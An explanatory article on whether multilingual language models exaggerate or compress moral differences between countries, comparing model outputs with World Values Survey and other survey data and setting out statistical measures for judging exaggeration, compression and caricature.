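# Do multilingual language models exaggerate moral differences between cultures?

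## What would it mean for a language model to exaggerate moral differences between cultures?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing in many languages. They can answer moral questions in those languages and estimate how people in a particular country would answer. Their answers vary with the language and the country, as people's do. Social scientists have surveyed moral opinion around the world for decades, so researchers can check against those surveys whether the differences in the models' answers are the right size and occur between the right countries.

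Some researchers already use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, a practice known as silicon sampling. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) notes that proponents offer it as a cheap and fast substitute for surveys, which now cost more and get fewer responses. If the models get cultural differences wrong, their answers will mislead the researchers who rely on them.

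### One question, three ways of asking it

Interviewers for the World Values Survey use the same questionnaire in dozens of countries. They ask people to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The survey recorded 1,503 usable answers in Germany and 1,200 in Iraq (World Values Survey, 2023), and 1,313 in Malaysia (World Values Survey, 2024). The averages and spreads below are calculated from the raw counts of these answers, without the weights that researchers apply to make a sample resemble the population, so official national figures may differ a little.

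| Country | Average answer | Within-country spread | "Never justifiable" | "Always justifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.4 | 2.8 | 6% | 40% |
| Malaysia | 4.6 | 2.5 | 17% | 3% |
| Iraq | 3.8 | 2.4 | 26% | 2% |

The within-country spread is the standard deviation of individual answers, roughly how far a typical person's answer is from the national average. It is large throughout the table. About 12% of Iraqis answered 7 or higher, and about the same share of Germans answered 4 or lower.

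The most direct way to put this question to a model is to ask for a country's average answer. The model might return 3.5 for Iraq, which the researcher compares with the real average of 3.8. Repeating this for sixty countries shows whether the model puts them in the right order and the right distance apart. It doesn't show how much Iraqis disagree with each other, because their average could also be 3.8 if everybody answered 3, 4 or 5.

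If a researcher runs the same prompt a thousand times to simulate a thousand Iraqis, the outputs vary because the software picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it adds, and at a temperature of zero the thousand outputs will be almost identical. The variation therefore reflects how the researcher configured the model and the model's uncertainty about a single answer, not how much people in Iraq disagree.

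A researcher can also ask the question in Arabic or German without naming a country. This tests whether language alone changes the model's moral answers, which matters because someone typing in Arabic may never mention a nationality. It is hard to choose which country's opinions to compare the answers with, since Arabic is the language of Iraq, Egypt and Morocco, among others. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) took this approach with Arabic, Czech, German, English and Chinese in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*. They conceded that languages and cultures are "at best approximately equivalent", and suspected that a model blends together the many settings in which people write Arabic, English or Chinese. Their models encoded different moral leanings in different languages, but the differences did not necessarily correspond to differences in human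 opinion. The models were small and predate today's chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. It is still a good reason not to assume that a difference between a model's answers in two languages reflects a difference between cultures.

The third approach is to describe one person, such as a married woman of 43 with a secondary education who lives in a small town in Iraq, and ask the model for that person's answer. Wang built such descriptions from 20 facts about each real survey respondent, using 685 respondents in each of 30 countries. In one version the model answered as the person, and in another it predicted what the person would answer. A researcher can compare each simulated answer with the real respondent's, and the spread of simulated answers within a country with the spread in the survey. Of the three approaches, only this one produces anything like a population,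 and even that may be an illusion if the country's name determines the answer and the age, schooling and marital status in the description change nothing.

Researchers can combine these approaches, for instance by describing an Iraqi in Arabic. They then need a comparison that separates the effect of the prompt language from that of the country label (the country or nationality named in the prompt).

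### Four ways to get the differences wrong

The German and Iraqi averages in the survey are 3.6 points apart. If a model puts Germany at 9 and Iraq at 2, it exaggerates the difference in the plainest sense, because its gap of 7 points is nearly double the survey's.

Compression is the reverse of exaggeration. A model that puts Germany at 6 and Iraq at 5 has the order right but has shrunk the gap to one point. A model can also compress the spread within a country. If simulated Germans typically differ from their average by 1 point and real Germans by 2.8, the model has compressed the disagreement among Germans, regardless of how it has changed the gap between Germany and Iraq.

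Misplacement means assigning answers to the wrong countries. If a model swapped two of the averages in the table, giving Malaysia 3.8 and Iraq 4.6, the between-country spread (the standard deviation of the national averages) would still be exactly right, because the three numbers would be the same. But the model would be wrong about both countries, and a test that measured only the size of the differences would miss the error.

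A model can match each country's average answer and still caricature its people, by making nationality predict their answers far more strongly than it does in reality. Suppose that, when asked about divorce, a thousand simulated Germans all answer 7 or 8 and average 7.4, while a thousand simulated Iraqis all answer 3, 4 or 5 and average 3.8. The answer alone would then reveal a simulated person's nationality. This is impossible with real people, because many Iraqis accept divorce and many Germans do not.

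These errors can occur together, sometimes in combinations that look contradictory. Say a model gives Germany an average of 6.5 and Iraq 4.5, with a within-country spread of only 0.5 in each. The gap has fallen from 3.6 points to 2, which is compression. But the real gap is about 1.4 times the within-country spread, and the simulated gap is 4 times the simulated spread. Measured against how much compatriots disagree, the model has exaggerated the difference almost threefold. A researcher who collected only averages would report that the model makes cultures too alike, while a colleague who simulated individuals would report stereotyping. Both would be correct. Some of the apparent conflict between published studies may come down to this, so a claim of "exaggeration" needs a unit: scale points, or multiples of the within-country spread. (The formulas come later.)

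### The surveys that serve as the yardstick

Most of the comparisons rely on a few surveys. *Aceptación del divorcio en el mundo* (Rojas López, 2026) reports that the seventh wave of the World Values Survey ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 66 countries, with 950 to 2,000 people in each. Its regional averages for the divorce question, which uses a ten-point scale, range from 3.8 in Africa to 7.35 in Oceania. EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures hosted by the University of California San Diego, lists other items from the same set that use this scale, including abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, tax cheating and bribery.

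The European Social Survey draws random samples of the population and covered 30 countries in its eleventh round. Many of its questions are about trust, politics, immigration or well-being, so it is more a test of whether a model can track national attitudes in general than moral attitudes in particular.

Psychologists designed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to measure what people count as morally important. It covers five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Respondents use six-point scales to rate how much they agree with certain moral statements and how relevant certain considerations are to right and wrong, such as whether someone did something disgusting. Critics have called the choice of five foundations contrived. A second version, by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, has six because it splits fairness into equality (everyone gets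 the same) and proportionality (people get what they earn).

The Global Study of Everyday Norms covers smaller matters, such as how appropriate a given behaviour is in a given situation. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 such norms. Each norm pairs one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations (John Templeton Foundation, *We're Getting More Tolerant*). Societies differed, but Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) describes the similarities as much greater than the differences. The survey is therefore a useful test for exaggeration, because a model that predicts large contrasts in everyday norms will overestimate how much societies differ.

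### People make these errors too

Psychologists studied the same problem in human judges long before anyone studied it in machines. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly college students, to describe the typical member of their own culture on 30 five-point scales, such as anxious to calm. Each scale matched one trait in a standard personality inventory. The researchers already had 11,479 ratings of real individuals on that inventory, made by people who knew them well, from 47 of the cultures, and 25,732 self-reports from 30 of the cultures.

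Any two raters from the same culture agreed only modestly about their typical compatriot (median correlation .17). But each culture had 81 raters on average, and their pooled ratings were very stable (median reliability .94, where 1 is perfect). So people in each culture shared a picture of their typical compatriot, but that picture was almost unrelated to the measured traits (median correlation .04).

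The imagined differences were also much bigger than the measured ones. Terracciano and colleagues used a scale on which 10 points equal one standard deviation. On conscientiousness, the imagined German-speaking Swiss scored 28 points above the imagined Indonesian, while the largest gap between any two cultures in ratings of real people was 8 points. These figures come from different questionnaires with different norms, so they can be compared only roughly. Comparisons between particular countries show the mismatch without relying on those figures. Germans rated their typical compatriot among the most conscientious and Chileans rated theirs among the least, yet when acquaintances rated real individuals, Germans averaged 52.3 and Chileans 52.2. Canadians and Americans had similar measured personality profiles (a correlation of .66), but their self-images were negatively correlated (−.53).

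Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, questioned the use of self-reports to judge stereotypes, arguing that people rate themselves against those around them. A punctual person in a very punctual country will claim to be about average, so national averages miss the difference they should capture. Heine and colleagues found that behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness correlated well with the stereotypes but poorly with the self-reports. Terracciano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that measured national averages do vary systematically and that self-reports and acquaintances' ratings agree about them. A later reply, *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013), added descriptions by 3,323 raters in 26 cultures, and these too were only weakly related to assessed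 personality. For conscientiousness in particular, Heine's objection still seems serious. It probably has less force for a question like the one about divorce, which does not invite people to compare themselves with their neighbours, although people in different countries may still use a ten-point scale differently.

*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) is closer to the present subject because it compares people's own moral views with the views others attribute to them. Its 2,212 American participants completed parts of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as themselves, as a "typical liberal" or as a "typical conservative". They correctly judged that liberals put more weight on care and fairness, and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity, but they overestimated the differences. Averaged over the comparisons, the real gap was 0.57 points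 and the imagined gap was 1.41, about two and a half times as large.

Graham and colleagues also compared the guesses with the answers of people at the two ends of the political scale, in case participants took "typical" to mean a textbook example more than an average person. Those extremes were 0.98 points apart, still less than the gap participants imagined between a typical liberal and a typical conservative. The participants were volunteers on a research website, who do not represent the country, but their guesses were still exaggerated when compared with the real answers of a national sample of 1,001 people. Both liberals and conservatives exaggerated how distinctive their own group was.

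People can exaggerate a difference while getting its direction right, as these Americans did, or firmly believe in differences that measurement does not find. Agreement does not rule out either error. Northern Italians, southern Italians and foreigners all believe that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners are cold and organised, yet the review *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reports that direct ratings do not distinguish the two populations. So a model's description of a country may be inaccurate even if residents recognise it or five other models produce the same one.

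Language models could make the same mistake because they learn from text, which contains reputations as well as opinions. The study *National character stereotypes mirror language use* found the relationship its title describes in Canadian and American tweets. Wang notes that naming a country may pull a model's answer towards what its people think or towards what others say about them, and that a match with the national average cannot show which happened. The informative cases are those where a country's reputation differs from its survey answers.

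## How large are the real moral differences between countries?

A person's country only weakly predicts how they will answer most questions about values, though it predicts answers on some moral topics better than on others. Researchers measure this with the country share of variance (or intraclass correlation), which is the fraction of all variation in answers that lies between countries. A share of 0 would mean that every country has the same average answer, and a share of 1 would mean that people within each country always agree. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (2025) reports that published estimates of culture's influence range from 2% to 36%, and argues that the figure depends on which part of life the question concerns.

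### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how much people in different countries agree about what matters in life. They used three datasets that measure values in different ways: students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement and rejected strong claims that culture determines people's values. Values linked to autonomy, relatedness and competence ranked high almost everywhere. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that members of a culture share.

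People with the same priorities can still reach different moral verdicts. For example, two people who both put family first can disagree about divorce. Serrano Montilla et al. (2020) studied one such verdict, whether violence by men against their partners is justifiable, using World Values Survey answers from 81,516 people in 54 countries. Differences between countries accounted for about 16% of the variation in answers. If the answers in every country followed a bell curve of the same width, the averages of two randomly chosen countries would typically differ by half a standard deviation of the answers within a country, and about 80% of the two countries' answers would overlap.

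Whether 16% is a lot depends on the comparison. *Progressing Discourse* counts anything above 15% as high, yet the other 84% of the variation is within countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, describe a continuing dispute over this. Fischer and Schwartz stress that values vary much more within countries than between them, while other scholars defend nations as powerful cultural units, arguing that nationality matters more than demographic divisions or religions that cross borders. Both sides could be right, since a fact about someone can predict little and still predict more than any other fact does. Wightman and her co-authors found something like this when they measured how closely people's answers to the European Social Survey matched those of ten language models. Country alone explained about as much of the variation in this match as 15 socio-demographic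 variables together, though the match is only an indirect measure of people's own values.

### Divorce is not like bribery

*Progressing Discourse* analyzes 243 World Values Survey questions in 59 countries, and a smaller set of 139 questions in 88 countries. Countries differed most on religion, sexuality, social capital (trust and social ties) and beliefs about out-groups. They differed less on economic values, the qualities people want in children, and science and technology. A model that shows large differences between countries on sexual morality may therefore be accurate, but differences that large on economic values would be a reason to suspect exaggeration.

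Moral questions divide in a similar way. *Do cultural values predict individuals' moral attitudes?* (2011) found that the survey's questions about debatable behaviour form two groups across cultures: personal and sexual matters, such as divorce, and dishonest or illegal acts, such as taking a bribe. Using data from more than 40 countries, the thesis *What is Right?* found that how much a culture values individual autonomy over embeddedness in the group predicted how lenient its people were about personal and sexual matters, but not about dishonesty.

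This shows that one familiar contrast between liberal and traditional societies doesn't extend to bribery. A model that portrays Germans as more tolerant than Iraqis of both divorce and bribery is applying that contrast beyond the topics where researchers found it. Attitudes to bribery could still vary considerably between countries for reasons unrelated to autonomy.

The thesis also reports that, in student samples from eight cultures, *societal* moral values (what people think their society holds to be right) differed more across cultures than *personal* ones. The World Values Survey asks for personal views. If a researcher asks a model what Iraqi society approves of and compares the answer with the survey, the model may seem to exaggerate only because it answered a question on which people also report larger differences.

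### Germany and Iraq on divorce

The divorce question shows how much two populations can overlap even when their averages are far apart. The averages for Germany and Iraq differ by 3.6 points, which is a large gap for this survey because it equals the whole range of regional averages that Rojas López reports. Yet many answers lie between the extremes, with about 48% of Germans choosing a number from 5 to 9 and about 62% of Iraqis choosing one from 2 to 6.

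If both sets of answers followed bell curves 1.4 within-country spreads apart, about half the Germans could be paired one-to-one with Iraqis who gave the same answer. A randomly chosen German would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Iraqi a little over four times in five. The curves are only an approximation, because the German answers cluster at 10. With the two countries weighted equally, nationality accounts for about 32% of the variance in answers.

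On the same question, Malaysia and Iraq are 0.8 points apart, which is a third of the within-country spread. Between these two countries, nationality accounts for less than 3% of the variance. The share of variance explained by nationality therefore depends partly on which countries are sampled, and a study that picks famously different nations will find a larger share than a study of neighbours.

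### Comparing whole distributions

Averages can also hide differences. Two countries can have the same average answer to a question when most people in one hold moderate views and the other is split into two opposed camps. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, built a measure called the cultural fixation index that compares the whole distribution of answers. They adapted it from a population genetics measure of how far two populations differ in their gene variants, replacing genes with survey questions and variants with answers.

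For a single question the calculation starts with the chance that two random people from the same country give different answers, H_g, averaged over the two countries. The chance that two random people from the pooled population differ is H_T. The index is

(H_T − H_g) / H_T

Suppose a third of people in one country answer yes to a question and two-thirds in the other do. Two random people from the same country disagree with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. In the pooled population, half the people answer yes, so two random people disagree with probability 1/2. The index is (1/2 − 4/9) ÷ 1/2, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if the same share answered yes in both countries, and 1 if everyone in one country answered yes and everyone in the other answered no.

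Muthukrishna and colleagues averaged the index over the questions they judged culturally transmissible, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. The right-hand column below shows some of their results as a hypothetical yes/no question, where the share of people answering yes in one country equals the share answering no in the other.

| Countries | Cultural fixation index | Share saying yes in each country |
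|---|---|---|
| United States and Canada | 0.026 | 42% and 58% |
| United States and Japan | 0.115 | 33% and 67% |
| United States and Egypt | 0.234 | 26% and 74% |
| Sweden and Colombia | 0.261 | 24% and 76% |

Egypt is further from the United States than any other country in the data, and even between these two countries the typical question looks like a 26–74 split. The index rises with the square of the gap in percentages, so Egypt's figure is nine times Canada's although its gap is three times as wide. The country share of variance behaves in much the same way, and a small value of either measure can make a difference seem more trivial than it is.

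Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) but very far from each other. A model that placed every country on one line from American to un-American would put them side by side, which would be a serious error. The index mixes moral questions with many others, so it reflects overall cultural distance. Someone interested in sexual morality would need to recalculate it using only the questions on that topic.

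Populations whose answers overlap on single questions can still be told apart by their answers to many. *Machine Learning Culture* measures the distance between two countries by how accurately a program can identify survey respondents' countries from their answers. Small differences can add up, so a program may often guess correctly from dozens of answers even when one answer would leave it close to chance. A simulated person may therefore be realistic if their nationality is obvious from a long questionnaire, but usually not if it is obvious from a single answer.

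### Why the survey figures are uncertain

Surveys contain errors, and a researcher who treats a survey as the truth will blame the model for them. An accurate model will seem to understate the differences between countries if a flaw in the survey widens them, and to exaggerate them if the flaw narrows them.

**Answering style.** People in some societies tend to choose the ends of a scale, while people in others prefer the middle. If two countries lean the same way on a question, this habit alone can create a gap between their averages, and an accurate model will then seem to understate the difference. The habit can also hide a real gap if the people with the stronger opinion answer more cautiously. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" to limit the problem. Merging also removes real differences of degree, because the data can't be used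 to distinguish a more liberal country from one whose people answer more emphatically. Their distances are therefore probably too small, and a model that captured the degree correctly would seem to exaggerate by comparison. Fischer and Schwartz tested whether answering style, or people's habit of rating themselves against their neighbours, could explain their results, and ruled out both.

Translation can make moral differences between countries look larger in surveys than they are. If a translator's word for "justifiable" is slightly stronger than the English one, the answers of everyone who responds in that language shift by roughly the same amount, which moves the national average but barely changes the spread within the country. One such shift might cancel a real difference, but over many languages, unrelated shifts will tend to push the averages apart. A model compared with those averages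 will then seem to understate the differences between countries, particularly if the researcher asked it every question in English.

Survey methodologists say a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every country. This requires at least that the same questions belong together in every country and that each is equally closely tied to the value behind it. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 warning that the World Values Survey's value scales fail this test outside advanced post-industrial democracies, and earlier studies that found better results for the European Social Survey's values questionnaire. The direction of the error is hard to predict. If a question is only loosely tied to the value in some countries, the answers there contain more noise, which widens the within-country spread. The standardised gap (the difference in averages divided by that spread)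 then looks too small, and a model would seem too extreme. If the question means something different in each country, the gap has no correct size, and calling a model flat or extreme makes little sense.

Social desirability bias can widen or narrow the differences that surveys find between countries. An Iraqi who accepts homosexuality has reason to hide that view in an interview, and a Swede who condemns it has a weaker reason to do the same. When people hide locally unpopular opinions, country averages move apart and the spread within each country shrinks, so a model that captured private opinion would seem to understate the differences between countries. On bribery, the bias should narrow the differences, because almost everyone knows that the respectable answer is "never", which pulls all countries to the same end of the scale. A model that reflected what people privately tolerate could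 then seem to exaggerate the differences.

**Student and online samples.** *Progressing Discourse* notes that university students in different countries may resemble each other more than they resemble their own compatriots. If so, a survey of students will understate national differences and make a model of the general population look too extreme. People who answer online surveys in poor countries are probably better educated than average, which would have the same effect. This may partly explain why an earlier online study of over 8,000 people in 30 countries, most of them students, found only moderate differences in moral codes. The objection applies less to Fischer and Schwartz because two of their three datasets came from representative samples.

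Muthukrishna and colleagues also calculated distances between regions within India, the European Union, China and the United States. Indian regions are 0.11 apart on average, almost as far apart as the United States and Japan. The average is 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. Religious communities within a country can also differ. A national average combines these groups, and the country share counts differences between them as disagreement among people in the same country, so it understates how much culture matters. A model that had learned the views of one Indian region or religion could describe that community quite well but look too extreme when compared with the national average.

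The survey data may be out of date. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ended in 2022, and some of its interviews took place during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Progressing Discourse* cites evidence that values of tolerance and self-expression have been diverging between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries have grown more alike. If that has continued, the survey understates today's gap between Sweden and Egypt, and an up-to-date model would seem to exaggerate that gap and understate the differences between neighbours. The fixation index in the table uses even older data, from interviews between 2005 and 2014. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* recalculated it with data up to the 2017 wave, using the earlier data for countries missing from the newer file.

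Researchers also introduce errors when they process the answers. Equaldex's *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a web page that displays World Values Survey results, labels answers of 1 to 3 "not justifiable" and 8 to 10 "justifiable", and leaves out everyone who answered 4 to 7. These moderates are often what two countries have most in common, so omitting them can make a reader expect a starker contrast than there is in the full answers.

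*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) replaced missing answers with zero before averaging responses on a scale that starts at 1 ("never justifiable"). This was meant to stop non-responses from affecting the averages, but the procedure as described counts each refusal as harsher than "never justifiable". If 10% of a country's respondents decline to answer and the rest average 5, the country's average falls to 4.5. If people refuse more often in conservative countries, where some of these topics are taboo, the measured gap between those countries and others grows, and an accurate model would appear to understate it.

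## How can exaggeration be told apart from accurate tracking?

Even with a perfect survey to compare against, checking whether a model exaggerates takes at least three measures for each question. These are the order of the countries, the distance between their averages, and how much people in the same country disagree. A single score isn't enough because a model might rank sixty countries correctly but double every gap between them, or spread them out by the right amount but in a random order.

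### The order of countries and the gaps between them

On the divorce question, each country has an average answer from the survey and another from a model. The signed error for a country is the model's average minus the survey's. The mean of these errors over all countries is the level offset, which measures how much more lenient or harsher the model's answers are than the survey's overall.

An offset doesn't change the gaps between countries. A model that put Germany at 6.4 and Iraq at 2.8 would be a point too low for both, but the two would still be 3.6 points apart, as in the survey. Someone who checked only Iraq might think the model was stereotyping it as strict. Offsets occur in practice. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models with the Global Study of Everyday Norms.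 All four rated everyday behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Researchers should subtract the offset before interpreting the error for one country. If the model exaggerates differences, the remaining errors are positive for countries above the survey average and negative for countries below it.

The correlation between the two sets of averages, r, measures how well the model's pattern of high and low countries matches the survey's. It is 1 when the patterns match perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. Doubling every gap between the model's country averages leaves r unchanged, so r can't be used to detect exaggeration.

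The between-country spread ratio, B, can:

B = the model's between-country spread / the survey's between-country spread

If B is 2, the model's averages are twice as spread out as the survey's, and if B is 0.5 they are half as spread out. But B doesn't measure whether the model puts each culture in the right position.

Some researchers report a slope instead. They fit a line that predicts the model's averages from the survey's, and the slope is how far the model's average rises for each point in the survey. Since r is the covariance of the two sets divided by both standard deviations, and the slope is the same covariance divided by the survey's variance, it follows that

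slope = r × B

A slope below 1 can result from exaggeration as well as compression. With r = 0.3 and B = 2, a model exaggerates the differences and mostly assigns them to the wrong countries, but the slope is 0.6. A model that ranks the countries perfectly and shrinks the gaps between them by 40% has the same slope.

The slope is still useful for judging a change to the prompt. Suppose a new prompt spreads the model's answers for the countries further apart. If the extra spread is random, B rises and r falls, so their product, the slope, stays about the same. The slope rises only if the extra spread agrees with the survey.

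Many studies simply measure how far the model is from the survey. With the offset removed, and the survey's between-country variance as the unit, the mean squared error is

1 + B² − 2rB

The table applies these formulas to five invented models, using a question where the survey's between-country spread is 0.8 points. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Invented model | r | B | Slope | Typical error (points) |
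|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking, gaps doubled | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Perfect ranking, gaps shrunk by 40% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Correct spread, random ranking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.13 |
| Weak ranking, spread doubled | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.56 |
| Same answer for every country | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

The model that doubles every gap has the same typical error as the model that gives every country the same answer, so error alone cannot distinguish them. Judging by error also favours compression. For any given r, the error is smallest when B equals r, so a model with weak information about countries minimises its error by keeping all its answers close to the world average, as a careful forecaster would. Estimates with B above r are therefore spread more widely than their accuracy justifies, even if B is below 1.

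In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), the models' outputs for all countries were close together, near the middle of the scale on almost every cultural dimension tested. The paper concludes that measuring distance from the survey is not enough, because a model that barely distinguishes countries still scores well on any country that happens to be near the middle.

Lin's concordance coefficient multiplies the correlation, r, by a penalty for any difference in level or spread. Wang found a median correlation of 0.44 across survey questions but a median concordance of only 0.04, which shows why a correlation shouldn't be read as accuracy. However, the coefficient can't distinguish exaggeration from understatement, because it penalises doubled and halved gaps equally. Both score 0.8 when there is perfect correlation and no difference in level.

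A model can put groups in the right order and still exaggerate the gaps between them. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a European Union survey about artificial intelligence and had them answer its questions. On an index of AI's perceived effects on working life, the age-group averages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 correlated with the survey's at 0.99 but were 2.1 times as spread out. On general attitudes to AI, Grok 4.1 Fast's averages for education groups correlated at 0.98 but were 3.4 times as spread out. High correlations are easy to get with so few groups, but the exaggeration is clear. For the 27 countries, the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.73, which leaves open whether the models also exaggerated national differences.

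### Disagreement within each country

A researcher who has simulated individual people can calculate the within-country spread ratio, W:

W = the model's within-country spread / the survey's within-country spread

If a model multiplies every gap between countries by B and every within-country spread by W, it multiplies the standardised gap (the gap divided by the spread) by B/W. When B is larger than W, nationality separates people more sharply in the simulation than in reality.

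The country share of variance changes in a related way. Total variance is the variance between countries plus the variance within them. If a fraction s of the survey's variance is between countries, the model turns that part into B²s and the rest into W²(1−s). The country share in the model is therefore

B²s / (B²s + W²(1−s))

For example, if a survey has a between-country spread of 0.8 points and a within-country spread of 2.4, the variances are 0.64 and 5.76, so the country share of the total variance is 0.64 / 6.40, or 10%. In a model's simulation of the same survey, the corresponding spreads might be 0.4 and 0.48.

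| | Survey | Model | Model / survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-country spread | 0.8 | 0.4 | B = 0.5 |
| Within-country spread | 2.4 | 0.48 | W = 0.2 |
| Standardised gap for countries 0.8 points apart in the survey | 0.33 | 0.83 | B/W = 2.5 |
| Country share of variance | 10% | 41% | |

If the model ranks the countries perfectly, it has halved every gap between them in scale points. But it has shrunk the spread of answers within countries to a fifth of its real size, so the standardised gaps are 2.5 times too large and the country share has quadrupled. If answers followed bell curves and two countries were one point apart in the survey, a random person from the more permissive country would give a higher answer than a random person from the other about 62% of the time in the survey and 77% in the simulation.

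The country share and the standardised gap both depend on B/W, so neither changes when B and W change by the same factor. A model with B and W both at 0.5 has flattened differences of every kind, but its country share is still 10%. Reporting B and W separately makes the flattening visible.

A model can have a low W and still predict well. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also trained conventional prediction programs on the survey answers. These programs predicted individuals' answers better than any of the language models did, but their predictions had only about half the spread of the real answers. Good predictions vary less than real answers when the available facts explain only part of people's opinions. For example, two 43-year-old Iraqi women with the same schooling may disagree about divorce, but the best guess for both is the same number.

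Wang found that, among people in the same country, five facts about a person (age, gender, years of education, income and political leaning) typically had a combined correlation of 0.21 with their answers. The best linear guesses based on those facts would therefore have a W of 0.21. Even if such guesses got every national average right, they would raise a country share of 10% to 72%. A high country share is therefore evidence of caricature only if the researcher asked the model for a set of answers that vary as people's do, rather than for its best guess about each person.

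A W near 1 can be misleading too, because random variation in the model's output also raises it. Running the model twice on the same descriptions shows how much of the variation is random. In Wang's repeat run, 95% of the within-country variance was random, so the descriptions explained very little of the difference between simulated people from the same country.

B and W are also linked because the scale has fixed ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, a country with an average of 9.5 can have a within-country spread of at most about 2.1. A model that pushes national averages towards the ends therefore has to reduce disagreement within those countries.

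### Comparing more than averages and spreads

Two sets of answers can have the same average and spread but different shapes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares the share of answers at or below each point on the scale and takes the largest difference. The Wasserstein distance is how far answers would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other. Suppose half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 9, while every simulated person answers 5. The averages match, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.5 and the Wasserstein distance is 4 points.

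Neither distance has a direction. An offset, a stereotype and a lack of disagreement can all produce the same value. To test for exaggeration, a researcher would have to compare the distance between real Germans and real Iraqis with the distance between simulated Germans and simulated Iraqis.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that the choice of measure should depend on what the simulated data are for. They separate predictive validity (whether each simulated answer matches the real person's), distributional validity (whether the spread and shape of the answers match) and substantive validity (whether relationships match, such as differences between groups). They don't combine these into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Their results support keeping the measures separate. On general attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals among the language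 models, but its answers had only 0.54 times the survey's spread. GPT-4.1 mini was less accurate about individuals, but its answers were much closer to the survey's distribution by Wasserstein distance. Grok 4.1 Fast's answers varied more than people's but matched the survey's distribution worst of the four models.

People's answers to different questions are also correlated. People who object to divorce are more likely than others in their country to object to abortion, and a simulation could match every national average while making this link far too strong. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduces a measure called self-correlation distance. It calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across repeated runs of the model, and measures how far apart the two sets of correlations are.

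Libovický compared four small models with survey data from six countries, using 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. The human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart from each other, while the models were roughly 1.1 to 2.1 from the human populations. A Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning first matched average answers best, but it was still 1.62 from the American data because its answers were too consistent with each other. This is weak evidence about whether models caricature countries, since repeated runs of one model are not a simulated population. It does show that a model can match average answers well even when its answers are unrealistically consistent.

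The same study found that common measures of distance often disagree. One of them, KL divergence, compares how often each answer occurs but ignores how far apart the answers are on the scale. Its correlation with mean squared difference was 0.83 for the Mistral model but only 0.28 for a Llama model. A ranking of models could therefore depend on which measure a researcher chooses.

### Noise, and questions that should stay separate

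Survey averages contain sampling error, which makes countries look more different than they are. Suppose the true between-country spread on a question is 0.3 points, the within-country spread is 2.4, and 54 people answer in each country. Sampling error would scatter the averages by about 0.33 points and raise the observed spread to 0.44. A perfect model would then have a B of 0.68, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that it compresses differences. With a true spread of 0.8, the same error would matter much less, and B would be 0.93. With 1,200 people per country, it would hardly matter.

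Random variation in a model's answers has the opposite effect on B, because it scatters the model's averages. Noise on either side lowers r.

Eriksson and colleagues had a median of 54 ratings for each combination of society and scenario, so they needed a correction. They randomly split the respondents in each society into two halves and calculated each half's averages. The sampling errors in the halves are independent, so whatever the halves share across societies reflects real differences, and the covariance between them estimates the true variance. The correlation between the halves, h, also shows how reliable the averages are. Each half is smaller than the full sample, so the Spearman–Brown formula adjusts the reliability upwards:

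reliability of the full sample = 2h / (1 + h)

The team estimated the reliability of the models' answers in a similar way, by comparing repeated calls. The corrected correlation is the observed correlation, r, divided by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if h is 0.6, the survey's reliability is 0.75. If the models' reliability is 0.9, an observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.37.

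In the actual study, the correction raised the average correlations from 0.23–0.33 to 0.26–0.40. The spread ratios rose only slightly, from 0.43–0.49 to 0.47–0.54. Noise therefore explains little of the mismatch between these models and the survey.

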